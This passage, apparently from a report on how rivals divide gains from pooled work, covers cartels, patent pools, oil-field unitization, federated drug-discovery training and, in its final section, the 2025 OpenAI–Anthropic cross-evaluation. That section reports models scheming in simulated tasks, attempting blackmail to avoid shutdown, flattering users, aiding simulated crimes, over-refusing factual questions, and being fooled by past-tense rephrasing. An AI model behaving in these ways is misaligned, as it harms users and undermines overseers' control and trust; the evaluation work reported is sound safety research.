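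The 81 cartels are only the ones that got caught, and very short-lived cartels are likely to escape notice, so the average life of all cartels may be shorter. The estimates for breakups without an outside investigation rest on only 32 cases. Trust may also explain some of the apparent effect of compensation schemes, since firms that already trust each other find it easier to set one up. Still, the evidence shows that rivals without a contract don't always cheat at once.

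Outside competition damaged the citric acid cartel more than its buy-back disputes did. The members raised European prices by 40% in 14 months, which drew in cheap imports from China. The cartel's share of world sales fell from around 70% in 1991 to 52% in 1994, and as the gain shrank, the members quarreled more about who was breaking the agreement. ADM told the European Commission that by May 1995 the cartel was "in total disarray". The FBI raided ADM in June 1995.

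### Tonnes and checkpoints

Some of this should help developers. A cartel profits by raising prices, which gives outsiders a reason to undercut it. Pooled safety work would profit developers, if at all, by improving their models, so an outsider would need better models to compete. Developers could also settle accounts regularly with payments, as the cartels did, so that a firm that fell behind in its contributions would owe money instead of causing a dispute.

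But payments for shortfalls require a measure of what each party contributed. Citric acid differs little between producers, yet Jungbunzlauer returned most of a 900-tonne consignment from Cerestar, saying the quality was poor. Safety data and evaluations vary far more, which makes contributions harder to measure.

The larger difference is that a developer that defects can keep benefiting from the model its partner shared. A cartel member that cheats keeps the extra profit from one period, then goes back to competing as before when the cartel ends. A developer that has received a checkpoint can delete the file, but its partner can't verify that no copy remains or undo what the developer's engineers have learned. The defector's later payoff is therefore higher than d, which makes the condition for a repeated deal harder to meet.

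Suppose the second developer could earn 6 a period instead of 4 after taking the first one's checkpoint and leaving. Under the Nash split, it would need a discount factor of (14 − 7)/(14 − 6) = 0.875 to stay, up from 0.7. A split of 11.7 and 8.3 would lower the requirement to 0.71 for both firms. If the checkpoint let the second developer earn 7 or more on its own, it would leave a deal that gave it a share of 7, however patient it was.

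Checkpoints do go out of date. If the stolen advantage lasted only one period after the breach, the second developer would need a discount factor of 0.74 under the Nash split, only slightly higher than before. The deal is therefore more fragile the longer a checkpoint can compete with newer ones.

The first developer could also keep the checkpoint, run the model on its own computers and let its partner send queries. It could then cut off access as soon as the partner stopped contributing. The partner would learn less from queries than from the model's parameters, so there would be less surplus to divide, but a larger share of the partner's benefit would end with the deal.

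## Patent pools and oil fields: dividing a gain by lawful contract

Companies that pool patents or run an oil field together under a lawful agreement can sue one another for breaking it, unlike members of a cartel. In both cases, getting everyone to sign has been harder than enforcing the agreement, and has depended largely on how the contract divides the proceeds.

### One license for the MPEG-2 patents

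In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together through one agent and share the royalties. A well-documented example is the pool for MPEG-2, a video compression standard adopted in the 1990s for DVDs and digital television. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Request for Business Review Letter Regarding the Licensing of Essential Patents* (1997), a letter from the owners' lawyers to the US government, describes how the owners set up the pool.

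Interested companies began meeting in September 1993 because anyone who made an MPEG-2 device would infringe patents belonging to many firms. An outside patent lawyer, Kenneth Rubenstein, directed a search for the essential patents, which are those that anyone following the standard would infringe. The searchers reviewed about 8,000 patent abstracts and studied 800 patents from more than 100 owners. Nine owners, including Sony, Philips and Columbia University, agreed to license at least 27 essential patents through a new company, MPEG LA. They believed these were most, but not all, of the essential patents.

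The pool charged $4 for a device that encoded or decoded video, $6 for one that did both, such as a camcorder, and 4 cents for a film on a disc sold to consumers. The owners divided each royalty in proportion to the number of pool patents each held in the countries where the product was made or sold. If all 27 patents covered a camcorder, an owner with nine of them would get $2 and an owner with one would get 22 cents, before costs.

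The contract left members little room to cheat. A patent is a public document, so no member could quietly contribute a worse version. A member could leave, but its patents stayed in every license MPEG LA had already granted. Independent accountants could check the manufacturers' books but were forbidden to pass commercial secrets to the members. Before licensing anyone, the owners also asked the Department of Justice for its view, and the Department did not object. Developers who pooled safety work might need to do the same.

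### Who joins a pool

Suppose nine owners each hold a patent that every device needs, and manufacturers buy 1 − R licenses when the royalties on a device add up to R. An owner that charges r while the others charge T in total earns r(1 − r − T), which is largest at r = (1 − T)/2. When all nine do this, each charges 0.1 and the total is 0.9. That total is far too high even for the owners, because each ignores the sales that the other eight lose because of its royalty. A pool of all nine would charge 0.5 in total.

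| Arrangement | Total royalty | Licenses sold | Each of eight owners earns | The ninth owner earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate licenses | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Eight in a pool, one outside | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.014 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| All nine in a pool, equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.250 |

The full pool creates a surplus of 0.16, and manufacturers benefit too because they pay less. But the ninth owner earns four times as much outside the pool as inside it, so every owner would like the other eight to form a pool without it. The MPEG-2 owners had some protection against this because each had promised the international standards body to license its patents on fair and reasonable terms. An owner that had made this promise couldn't charge whatever it liked outside the pool.

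Paying by patent count can also drive owners away. In the model, an owner with one essential patent can block production as effectively as an owner with ten, so each of the nine owners would earn 0.010 without a deal. Nash's rule would give each of them 0.028. If the pool paid by patent count, an owner with one of the 27 patents would get 0.009, less than the 0.010 it would earn without a pool.

In *To join or not to join*, Layne-Farrar and Lerner (2011) studied how often firms stay out of patent pools. They pointed out that theorists had almost always assumed every firm with a relevant patent would join. This assumption is usually difficult to test because nobody knows which firms could have joined and didn't. The two researchers chose pools built around technical standards, where it is fairly clear which patents are eligible, so they could compare the patents in each pool with those left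 out.

They found that firms that both own patents and sell products are more likely to join than firms that only own patents. This is probably because a firm that makes camcorders, for example, pays royalties as well as collecting them, so it gains from a lower total royalty even if its share of the income is small. Among firms that joined, those whose patents were of similar value appeared more likely to accept a split by patent count. This fits the model, but it doesn't prove that splitting by patent count kept other firms out, since a pool's founders can choose a rule to suit the members they expect.

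The great advantage of simply counting patents is that nobody has to agree on what any single patent is worth. In *Pricing Patents for Licensing in Standard Setting Organizations*, Layne-Farrar, Padilla and Schmalensee (2007) considered the same idea, which they called numeric proportionality, as a way to judge whether royalties are fair. AI developers resemble the camcorder makers because each would use the pooled work in its own products. But they differ much more from one another in what they could contribute, which makes a simple count harder to accept.

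### When a pool harms customers

The nine patents in the model are complements, since each is useless without the others. If two patents instead did the same job, their owners would compete and push the royalty towards zero. A pool would raise it to 0.5, so the owners would still gain, but at their customers' expense.

A competition authority may not know whether a pool's patents are complements or substitutes. Lerner and Tirole (2003), in *Efficient Patent Pools*, proved that it can screen pools by requiring that members stay free to license their patents separately. This requirement affects only pools that would otherwise reduce welfare. With two complementary patents, separate licenses would cost 0.67 in total and the pool's license 0.5, so nobody would buy separately. With two substitutes, either owner could undercut the pool, and competition would bring the royalty back down.

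The MPEG-2 owners kept the freedom to license their patents separately. Lerner, Strojwas and Tirole (2005), in *The Design of Patent Pools*, examined the terms of 63 pools and found them consistent with the prediction that pools of complementary patents more often allow separate licensing.

A similar clause would suit developers. If one has good tests for help with biological weapons and another has good tests for hacking, the tests are complements, and the developers would lose little by letting each other sell them elsewhere. But both would also keep selling rival models. Gallini (2015) studied pools whose members own products that compete with the pool's. Such a pool can still be good for competition, for example if a higher price for one product leads the seller of the other to raise its price too. Even so, customers are better off when an outsider owns the competing product.

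### Many wells in one reservoir

An oil reservoir often lies under land that belongs to many people. In the United States the oil becomes the property of whoever brings it to the surface, and it flows underground towards places where pumping has lowered the pressure. A company that leaves oil in the ground may lose it to a neighbor. Each company therefore drills more wells and pumps faster than it would if it had the reservoir to itself. The pressure drops, gas escapes from the oil, and the oil thickens until much of it is stuck in the rock for good.

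Libecap and Wiggins (1985) collected evidence of the waste in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*. A one-acre lot in Kilgore, Texas, had 27 producing wells. At the Kelly-Snyder field, also in Texas, pressure fell by 46% in five years.

The most complete remedy is unitization, in which one company operates the whole field and the others receive agreed shares of the net revenue. The operator then has no neighbor to race against. The trade press of the 1940s estimated that, in fields where dissolved gas drives the oil out, early unitization would recover two to five times as much oil as unrestrained pumping.

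Partial agreements help less than full ones. The owners of the Slaughter field in Texas could not agree on one unit and ended up with 28 separate areas. To stop oil from crossing the boundaries, they spent more than $150 million drilling 427 water-injection wells, none of which they needed for producing oil.

The agreement has to divide costs as well as revenue. *Contracting and the Commons*, a chapter comparing Gary Libecap's work with Elinor Ostrom's, reports Libecap's view that owners' interests are better aligned when each bears costs in proportion to its benefits. Suppose a new well costs 100 and brings in only 50. An owner that receives 30% of the revenue and pays 10% of the cost gains 5, so it votes for the well. If it pays 30% of the cost, it loses 15 and votes against the well.

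The same rule would stop developers from voting for wasteful training runs at each other's expense. It wouldn't make them work hard, and lack of effort was the problem when the generalist and the specialist split their revenue. Oil owners largely avoid this problem because the operator does the work and the other owners have little effort to withhold.

### What the owners could not verify

To set the shares, the owners had to estimate what each lease would contribute. They could all check its number of wells and past oil production, but not how much oil lay beneath it, how easily that oil would flow through the rock, or how much would drift in from neighboring leases. A well reveals only the rock close to it, and each company's engineers had their own ways of guessing what lay between wells. The companies also had private production records, which their rivals had no reason to trust.

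On the Prentice field in west Texas, the companies' estimates of porosity, the share of the rock that can hold oil, differed by 60% to 100%. The dispute helped delay an agreement for nine years. In a companion study, *Oil field unitization*, Wiggins and Libecap (1985) concluded that private negotiations generally failed, mainly because of unequal information about what the leases were worth.

Suppose three leases of equal size would yield 60, 100 and 140 without a deal, and unitization would raise any group's total by a quarter. All three together would produce 375, a surplus of 75. If everyone could verify the yields, Nash's rule would give each owner 25 more than it would get alone, for payoffs of 85, 125 and 165.

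Now suppose each owner knows only its own yield, and the public estimate is 100 for every lease. The obvious split is 125 each. The owner of the best lease refuses, because it would get 140 alone. The other two could still unitize and produce 200, but an equal split would give each of them 100, and the middle owner would have nothing to gain. Raising the best lease's share would solve the problem if the others could tell which lease it was. If they took an owner's word for it, all three would claim to have the best lease.

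Libecap and Wiggins found that the most productive leases were the most likely to stay out, because their value was the most uncertain and their owners had the most to gain from waiting for better estimates. Pooled training unravels in a similar way when data quality is hidden. Small companies were especially likely to hold out, because a small company with one good lease lost little from the delay, while a large company with leases across the field would lose on some of them.

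The owners also couldn't start with rough shares and correct them later. After unitization, the operator closes some wells and uses others for injection, which changes how the oil moves. Nobody can then tell which lease a barrel came from, or which it would have come from without the unit. None of the agreements that Libecap and Wiggins studied, from three states between 1948 and 1975, updated its shares once the unit was running.

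As a field empties, the owners' estimates converge and a deal gets easier to reach, but by then they have lost much of what they could have gained from it.

### Signing early and outvoting holdouts

The three states had very different rules for forming units, and Libecap and Wiggins compared the results. The table gives the percentage of each state's oil that came from field-wide units.

| State | How owners formed a unit | 1948 | 1961 | 1975 |
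|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | By majority, usually before anyone found oil | 58% | 71% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | By 85% of the owners from 1945 and 63% from 1951, after drilling | 9% | 28% | 38% |
| Texas | Unanimously, after drilling | 0% | 11% | 20% |

On federal land, companies that unitized could keep their leases longer and hold more acres than the law otherwise allowed. They typically agreed within six months of identifying a promising formation, and they divided costs and returns by acreage. In the example with three leases, nobody at that stage knows which lease is worth what, so each owner expects 100 without a deal and 125 with one, and all three sign.

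The timing seems to have mattered more than the federal rewards. The same rewards applied on older federal fields, where companies had drilled before trying to unitize, but the talks there dragged on and often broke down. Wyoming's largest field, Salt Creek, was discovered in 1917 and had no unit until 1939.

Oklahoma allowed a large majority to force the other owners into a unit. In the example, two of the three owners make up 67%, enough under the 63% rule but not under the earlier 85% rule. They would outvote the owner of the best lease, who would get 125 instead of 140. The field as a whole would gain 75, but that owner would be worse off than with no deal, which violates individual rationality. Majorities often used this power. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, 134 had units that some owners had not approved.

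Companies that stood to lose from compulsory unitization laws fought them in the legislatures. Texas had many small producers, and they blocked a compulsory law for decades because state rules already let them pump more oil per acre. Antitrust law effectively forbade unitization in Texas until 1949. According to Weaver (1986), Texas was the only producing state without a unitization statute by 1985, although its owners had achieved substantial unitization.

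After adjusting for field size and depletion, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that federal policy raised Wyoming's share by an average of 58 percentage points over Texas's, which matches the unadjusted difference in their data. Their estimate for Oklahoma is 37 points, but the unadjusted difference averages only 16, so this estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. Three states are also a small sample. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* argues that the influence of large and small companies does not fully explain why Oklahoma and Texas chose such different laws, and also considers patterns of land ownership. If land ownership also affects how easily companies reach a deal, some of the gap between the two states may not be due to the voting rule.

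A signed contract doesn't guarantee the gain, either. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, argue that unit contracts leave so much unsettled that the owners may obstruct one another, and then unitization may do no better than competitive pumping.

### Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem

Better negotiators might not have saved the oil talks. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can defeat any bargaining procedure. Their theorem concerns a seller to whom an object is worth s and a buyer to whom it is worth b. Each knows its own value and only the probabilities of the other's. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale is worthwhile. Ideally, a procedure would meet these conditions when both parties act in their own interest:

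- They trade whenever b is greater than s, and never when it is smaller.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, given what it knows.
- Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

The theorem says that no procedure can meet all of them.

The difficulty arises, for example, when the buyer's value b and the seller's value s are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they trade at the midpoint of their reported values, the buyer has a reason to understate its value and the seller to overstate its own, since each can move the price in its favor. To remove this incentive, each party's price must not depend on its own report. The buyer then pays s and the seller receives b. But b is greater than s in every trade, so an outsider has to supply the difference, which averages 1/6 and is the entire gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no cleverer scheme avoids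 the need for a subsidy. Some of the payment schemes for pooled training need outside money for much the same reason.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades fail. Suppose each side names a price and they trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's price is higher. There is an equilibrium in which they trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only about 16% of the possible gain. For these probabilities, no other procedure without a subsidy loses less.

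The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem helps explain why the oil laws worked, although it deals with sales rather than unit agreements and leaves out that a lease's value depends partly on facts the neighbors know. It assumes that the parties know what the deal is worth to them before they decide whether to take part. If they commit earlier, as companies did on federal land, the obstacle disappears, and a scheme that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet described in 1979 is efficient and needs no outside money. Oklahoma's law instead dropped the condition that nobody expects to lose.

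Nash assumed that the bargaining parties are fully informed about each other. A contract can come close to that assumption when outsiders can count the contributions, as they could with the MPEG-2 patents, and a fixed split can then hold. But if each party has private knowledge of what its own part is worth, the parties may never agree on the numbers needed to apply Nash's rule.

### Valuing checkpoints and test suites

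An auditor can count a checkpoint's parameters, run it and score it on standard tests, but can't easily tell whether the developer is keeping back a better one. The checkpoint's value to the recipient depends on what the recipient has already worked out, and a recipient that wants a low price will say it learned little from the checkpoint. Both sides therefore have private information, like the buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model. This probably makes a checkpoint more like an oil lease than a patent, though a buyer can query a checkpoint before paying.

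A suite of safety evaluations looks more like a bundle of patents, because it consists of separate tests that anyone can count. But a developer paid per test could submit many versions of the same question. Counting worked for MPEG-2 because an expert first used the published standard to decide which patents were essential. Developers would need a similar reference, such as an agreed list of dangers that every model must be tested for. An independent expert could then admit only tests that caught failures the others missed.

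Inspection is riskier for tests than for patents. Anyone may read a patent, because the law forbids using the invention without a license. A rival that has read a test suite can copy it, or train a model to pass it, without leaving much evidence. The expert would have to keep the tests from the other members until they signed, much as MPEG LA's accountants kept manufacturers' figures from the patent owners.

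Experience with oil fields suggests that developers should agree on shares before they know what they will contribute. This might work for a danger that none of them has studied yet, since each could expect to find about as much as the others. It would be harder for checkpoints, because each developer already knows its computing budget and has seen its own unreleased models. The shares would also be hard to correct later, because developers that had trained on each other's material would struggle to tell whose contribution had produced an improvement, just as nobody can trace a barrel of oil to its lease after unitization. A developer that turned out to have given more than its share reflected would want to leave. It could keep copies of everything it had received, whereas an oil company can't take its part of the reservoir with it.

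## Ten drug companies that trained models together

From 2019 to 2022, ten competing drug companies trained AI models together in a project called MELLODDY while keeping their data secret from one another. This is the closest real case of rivals pooling training. All ten ended up with better models without using a formula to divide the gain.

### What each company brought

Drug companies run laboratory tests called assays to find out what a compound does, such as whether it blocks a certain protein or harms the heart. They train models on the results to predict how other compounds will behave, so they can avoid making ones that would probably fail.

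The ten companies included Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. According to NVIDIA, which was a partner, two universities and four startups also took part.

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project worked. The companies had collected their data over decades and treated it as a trade secret, since patents protected very little of it. Together, their data covered more than 40,000 assays and about 20 million compounds, with about 100 million measurements for the main prediction tasks and some 2 billion from cheaper, cruder tests. Even so, far less than 1% of the cells would be filled in a grid with a row for every compound and a column for every assay.

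Each company chose which assays to include and prepared the data on its own premises, following a manual the partners had approved. It removed the names of the assays and their protein targets before loading the data onto the platform. Shared software caught implausible values, but nobody could tell whether a company had left out its most valuable assays.

Taxpayers paid part of the cost of MELLODDY. The project belonged to the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and EFPIA, the drug industry's European federation. EFPIA's *Industries contribution to IMI projects* puts the budget of the program's second phase, from 2014 to 2024, at €3.276 billion, with up to €1.638 billion from the EU and €1.425 billion from EFPIA in kind, mostly as staff time and materials. The EU's money supported universities and other partners, and the drug companies received none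 of it. Computing for the third and largest year of training cost $1.189 million, or about $119,000 per company, which is low by the standards of AI.

### A shared trunk and private heads

The companies wanted to learn from one another's results, but each was trying to predict the outcomes of its own assays. MELLODDY therefore split each company's neural network into a trunk that all ten shared and a head that only that company had.

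The network receives a compound as a list x of about 32,000 yes-or-no facts about its chemical structure. In the simplest version, the trunk turns this list into a shorter set of numbers h, and company p's head turns h into predictions for that company's assays:

h = σ(W₀x) and ŷₚ = Wₚh

Here W₀ holds the trunk's parameters, Wₚ holds the head's, and σ is a fixed function that lets the network learn more than straight-line relationships. Training looks for the parameters that make the weighted sum of all the companies' errors as small as possible:

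w₁L₁(W₀, W₁) + w₂L₂(W₀, W₂) + … + w₁₀L₁₀(W₀, W₁₀)

In each round, a company calculates how to change the trunk and its own head to reduce its errors. It adjusts the head privately and sends only the proposed trunk change to a central server. The server adds up the ten proposals and returns the total, so every company's trunk changes in the same way. If one company has tested a family of compounds thoroughly, the trunk learns to represent that family well, and another company can use that representation through its own head without anyone revealing a compound or an assay.

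An attacker who saw one company's proposed changes could still tell with over 90% accuracy whether that company had trained on a particular compound, which might reveal what drugs it was planning. The companies therefore hid their proposed changes using secure aggregation.

Suppose three companies want to change a trunk parameter by 2, 5 and −1. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, say 40 for the first and second companies, 7 for the first and third, and 13 for the second and third. One member of the pair adds this number to its message and the other subtracts it. The companies then send 49, −22 and −21, which add up to 6, as the true values do. MELLODDY's companies added another mask that only they could remove, so the server could not work out even the total.

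This protection fails with only two companies, because either could subtract its own change from the total to get the other's. It also weakens if a company drops out partway, since the others can compare the totals before and after. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups.

### Small gains, unevenly spread

To measure the benefit of training together, each company also trained a model on only its own data. The accuracy of these solo models served as the disagreement point, rather than an amount of money.

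The project reported each gain as a percentage of the gap between the solo model's score and a perfect score. The typical gain was 4% for predicting whether a compound is active and 2% for predicting how strong its effect is. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former colleague of the project's leader, gives the largest average gains as 12.5% and 4.8%. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, puts the solo models' scores at 0.6 to 0.8 on the first task and 0.3 to 0.4 on the second, where 1 is perfect. The table applies the reported gains to the middle of each range.

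| Task | Solo score | With the typical gain | With the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the compound active? | 0.70 | 0.712 | 0.738 |
| How strong is its effect? | 0.35 | 0.363 | 0.381 |

The review calls these improvements modest, which seems right. The joint models could also make confident predictions about more kinds of molecules, but accounts differ on how many. Oldenhof and colleagues report a typical increase of 10%, the review 12%, and the blog post 5.5%. The blog post notes that even 5.5% of a million compounds is 55,000, although most of the additional predictions were that a compound would do nothing.

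*MELLODDY* (2022), the project's results paper, reports markedly higher gains for assays of safety and of how the body absorbs and processes a drug. This is probably because companies run similar versions of these tests whatever disease they are working on. More data kept improving the models, but by less and less.

### Dividing the gain without money

Each company kept whatever improvement its own model got. Oldenhof and colleagues describe no payments between the companies, and the system would have made fair payments hard to calculate. They note that partners who sold a jointly trained model would need to score each partner's contribution to divide the proceeds. The standard method is the Shapley value, which averages what a participant adds over every order in which the participants could have joined. Calculating it exactly often takes too much computation to be practical, and the usual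 shortcuts rely on each participant's separate updates, which secure aggregation hides.

If payments were allowed, Nash's rule would have required the companies that gained most to compensate the others. Without payments, the companies could still have used the rule to choose the weights w₁ to w₁₀, because a higher weight makes the trunk fit that company's own assays more closely. But they gave every data point equal weight, so companies with more data had more influence. They considered schemes that gave the companies more equal influence, but equal weight per data point produced better models.

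Each company could compare the joint and solo models and use the better one for each assay. If the joint model did badly on an assay, the company lost only its time and computing costs. The deal therefore came close to guaranteeing individual rationality, meaning that no company would be worse off than on its own, without any negotiation over shares.

### Why the companies stayed

Oldenhof and colleagues don't say what the consortium agreement required of a company that left early or withheld data. But the design removed much of the temptation. A company that held back data from an assay would get a trunk less suited to that assay. It could train a head on the missing data later, but the other companies' problems would already have shaped the trunk.

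Sabotage would also have been difficult. MELLODDY's companies all ran the same audited code, so they had little chance to add noise to their updates the way firms do in Dorner and colleagues' model. An outside firm, Cirosec, checked the platform's security, and each company's own experts reviewed it. At least three companies had to review every later change. A company could still have corrupted its own training data, but Oldenhof and colleagues argue that this would probably hurt its own model most.

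MELLODDY ran one round of training a year for three years, and all ten companies benefited, even though a fixed end date can make a repeated deal break down. The deal probably held because cheating in any round would have gained a company very little, so even in the last round no company had much reason to stop sharing.

Public funding probably mattered more for getting the project started than for holding it together. The companies had no EU grants of their own to lose, but they got a platform that others had helped pay for and that no single competitor controlled. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, records a plan to later offer the technology to other drug companies for a fee.

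The most important reason is that the companies sell drugs, and the models are only tools for finding them. Developing a drug takes 13 years on average, according to NVIDIA, and about 90% of candidates that reach clinical trials fail. A rival with a slightly better model might have a better drug many years later, perhaps for a different disease. That loss is too remote to outweigh an immediate improvement in a company's own research.

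### Protein structures, 2025 and 2026

Drug companies have since tried pooled training again, this time without an EU program behind it. The Berlin company Apheris runs the AI Structural Biology network, which has nine members. The network's first project began in March 2025 with AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, as Fierce Biotech's *BMS and Takeda dive into AI data pool* reported. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October.

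The five companies fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules attached to them. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, they needed private data because only about 10,600 of the more than 240,000 protein structures in the main public archive contain an approved or experimental drug.

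Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes a joint training run of about a month, for which each company supplied several thousand structures and 16 high-end GPUs. Each company sent an update of roughly 2 gigabytes every few minutes, and no round could finish until all five updates had arrived. Apheris chose this method mainly so that all the companies would contribute equally. It keeps them training at the same pace but can't make their structures equally useful. A company that wasn't ready had to wait for the next cycle.

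The results look much better than MELLODDY's. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports tests on 1,056 structures that the companies had held back. The share of high-quality predictions of how a protein and a molecule fit together rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share of predictions with the molecule in the correct position rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The joint model also scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than the best public model that Apheris tested.

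These figures overstate what the companies gained by cooperating, because each could have fine-tuned OpenFold3 on its own structures. Apheris reports that the joint model beat every model fine-tuned by a single company, but its summary doesn't give the margin, the number that matters for bargaining. The test structures are also private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

Dividing the gain is simpler than in MELLODDY. Only the members that join a project receive the finished model, which they own jointly and which is the same for all of them. This gives a company a reason to join, but no reward for bringing better data than its partners.

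At least some of the companies thought the exchange was worth repeating. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are now training a second model with AstraZeneca to predict how tightly small molecules bind to proteins. Johnson & Johnson has been in all three projects, counting MELLODDY, where its subsidiary Janssen was one of the ten companies.

Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data, as *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes. Lilly keeps control of the models, so it doesn't have to trust a group of equals to keep contributing.

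### When the model is the product

The trunk would be most of what a frontier developer sells. If two developers shared a trunk and kept only small private heads, they would be close to the case in Werner and colleagues' analysis where firms earn nothing. Drug companies are more like the firms in Tsoy and Konstantinov's analysis that sell dissimilar products and can share a lot without taking each other's customers.

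Companies whose main advantage is their model seem to behave differently, even within drug research. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has kept the workings of its system secret. Scientific American reported that AlQuraishi was impressed by the system's predictions for molecules very unlike those it had trained on. One company is weak evidence, but its secrecy is what the economic models would predict.

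The drug companies' method might suit something narrower, such as a classifier that detects requests for help with biological weapons. Each developer has records of suspicious conversations that it can't show to a rival. The developers could train a shared trunk on these records and keep private heads that apply their own policies. MELLODDY's platform also allowed for a shared head covering standard tests, such as commercial safety panels, and only the companies that contributed to those tests would receive it. A similar rule would stop a developer from taking the classifier without supplying any examples.

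Such a project would need at least three developers, since secure aggregation can't protect two from each other. They would all have to be willing to run the same network, which is easier to arrange for a small classifier than for a frontier model whose design is secret. An update for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would also be about a thousand times larger than the ones the drug companies exchanged.

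AI developers might also have too little data to pool. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) points out that joint training can't make up for data the whole industry lacks, such as data on whether drugs work in patients. AI developers may see plenty of attempted fraud but few serious attempts to build a biological weapon. They would probably learn more about the rarest dangers by sharing the tests they have designed than by combining their records.

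## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, called this a rare collaboration at a time of fierce competition. Neither company has reported paying the other, so the exchange gives some idea of how far rivals will cooperate without payment.

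### The models and the access

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Customers could already use all six models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August, was not among them.

OpenAI tested the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, an interface that lets a program send questions to a model and receive its answers. An API doesn't reveal a model's parameters, so OpenAI never held a copy of Claude. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside their models because these would have interfered with the tests.

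| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models it opened to its rival | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| What its rival tested | Obeying the developer's instructions, resisting disguised requests, inventing facts, scheming | Helping with misuse, flattering users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Good news it received | Its models were the best at putting the developer's instructions above the user's | o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures |
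| Bad news it received | Its models refused up to 70% of factual questions | Three of its models readily helped with simulated crimes |

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI asked the models about real people and other matters of fact, with web browsing turned off. The Claude models rarely gave a false answer, but only because they often declined to answer. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more mistakes. On a separate set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so they differed mainly in how willing they were to guess. Both Claude models refused about a third of the history questions. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the music questions and Opus 4 refused 62%.

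OpenAI tested whether the Claude models would give forbidden help by disguising each of 60 questions in about 20 ways. The models were most easily fooled when a question was in the past tense. When asked for the most effective tactics for promoting racism "in the past", both models gave a list.

Anthropic's models scored lower than o3 and o4-mini overall, but OpenAI's researchers read many of the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord wanted to hide a prejudice against families and disabled people from prospective tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. The grader marked this as a failure. A company would have good reason to complain if its rival published such a score without checking it.

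OpenAI also looked for scheming, meaning that a model secretly breaks rules or lies about what it has done. With Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, OpenAI had built 13 simulated situations, such as an impossible programming task. It ran each 100 times per model. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and o4-mini and Opus 4 schemed more. Overall, the two companies' models performed almost the same.

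### What Anthropic found

Anthropic relied heavily on AI agents as testers in its side of the exercise, reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. One agent carried out 50 investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns of conversation. Anthropic's researchers also hand-wrote fictional scenarios in which a model had an opportunity to do something harmful.

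The most serious findings concerned misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. The Claude models and o3 were much more resistant, though Opus 4 sometimes helped too.

Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. In the worst cases, a model questioned a simulated user's paranoid beliefs but later endorsed them. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. All the models would also attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave them a strong motive and a clear opportunity.

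o3 wrongly refused requests in about 4% of Anthropic's most extreme scenarios, the highest rate of any model, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Claude, however, looked too ready to refuse in OpenAI's tests. These results are compatible because OpenAI measured caution about stating facts, while Anthropic measured caution about fulfilling requests.

The scores are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic used Claude models to summarize and grade much of the material, and most of its tests ran in a format that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's conversations about conflicting instructions came from people who had been attacking OpenAI's own models, so those conversations could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. But the exercise is hard to dismiss as an advertisement, because both companies published results that favored their rival. Anthropic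 reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Opus 4, Anthropic's own most capable model at the time.

### What the bargain was worth

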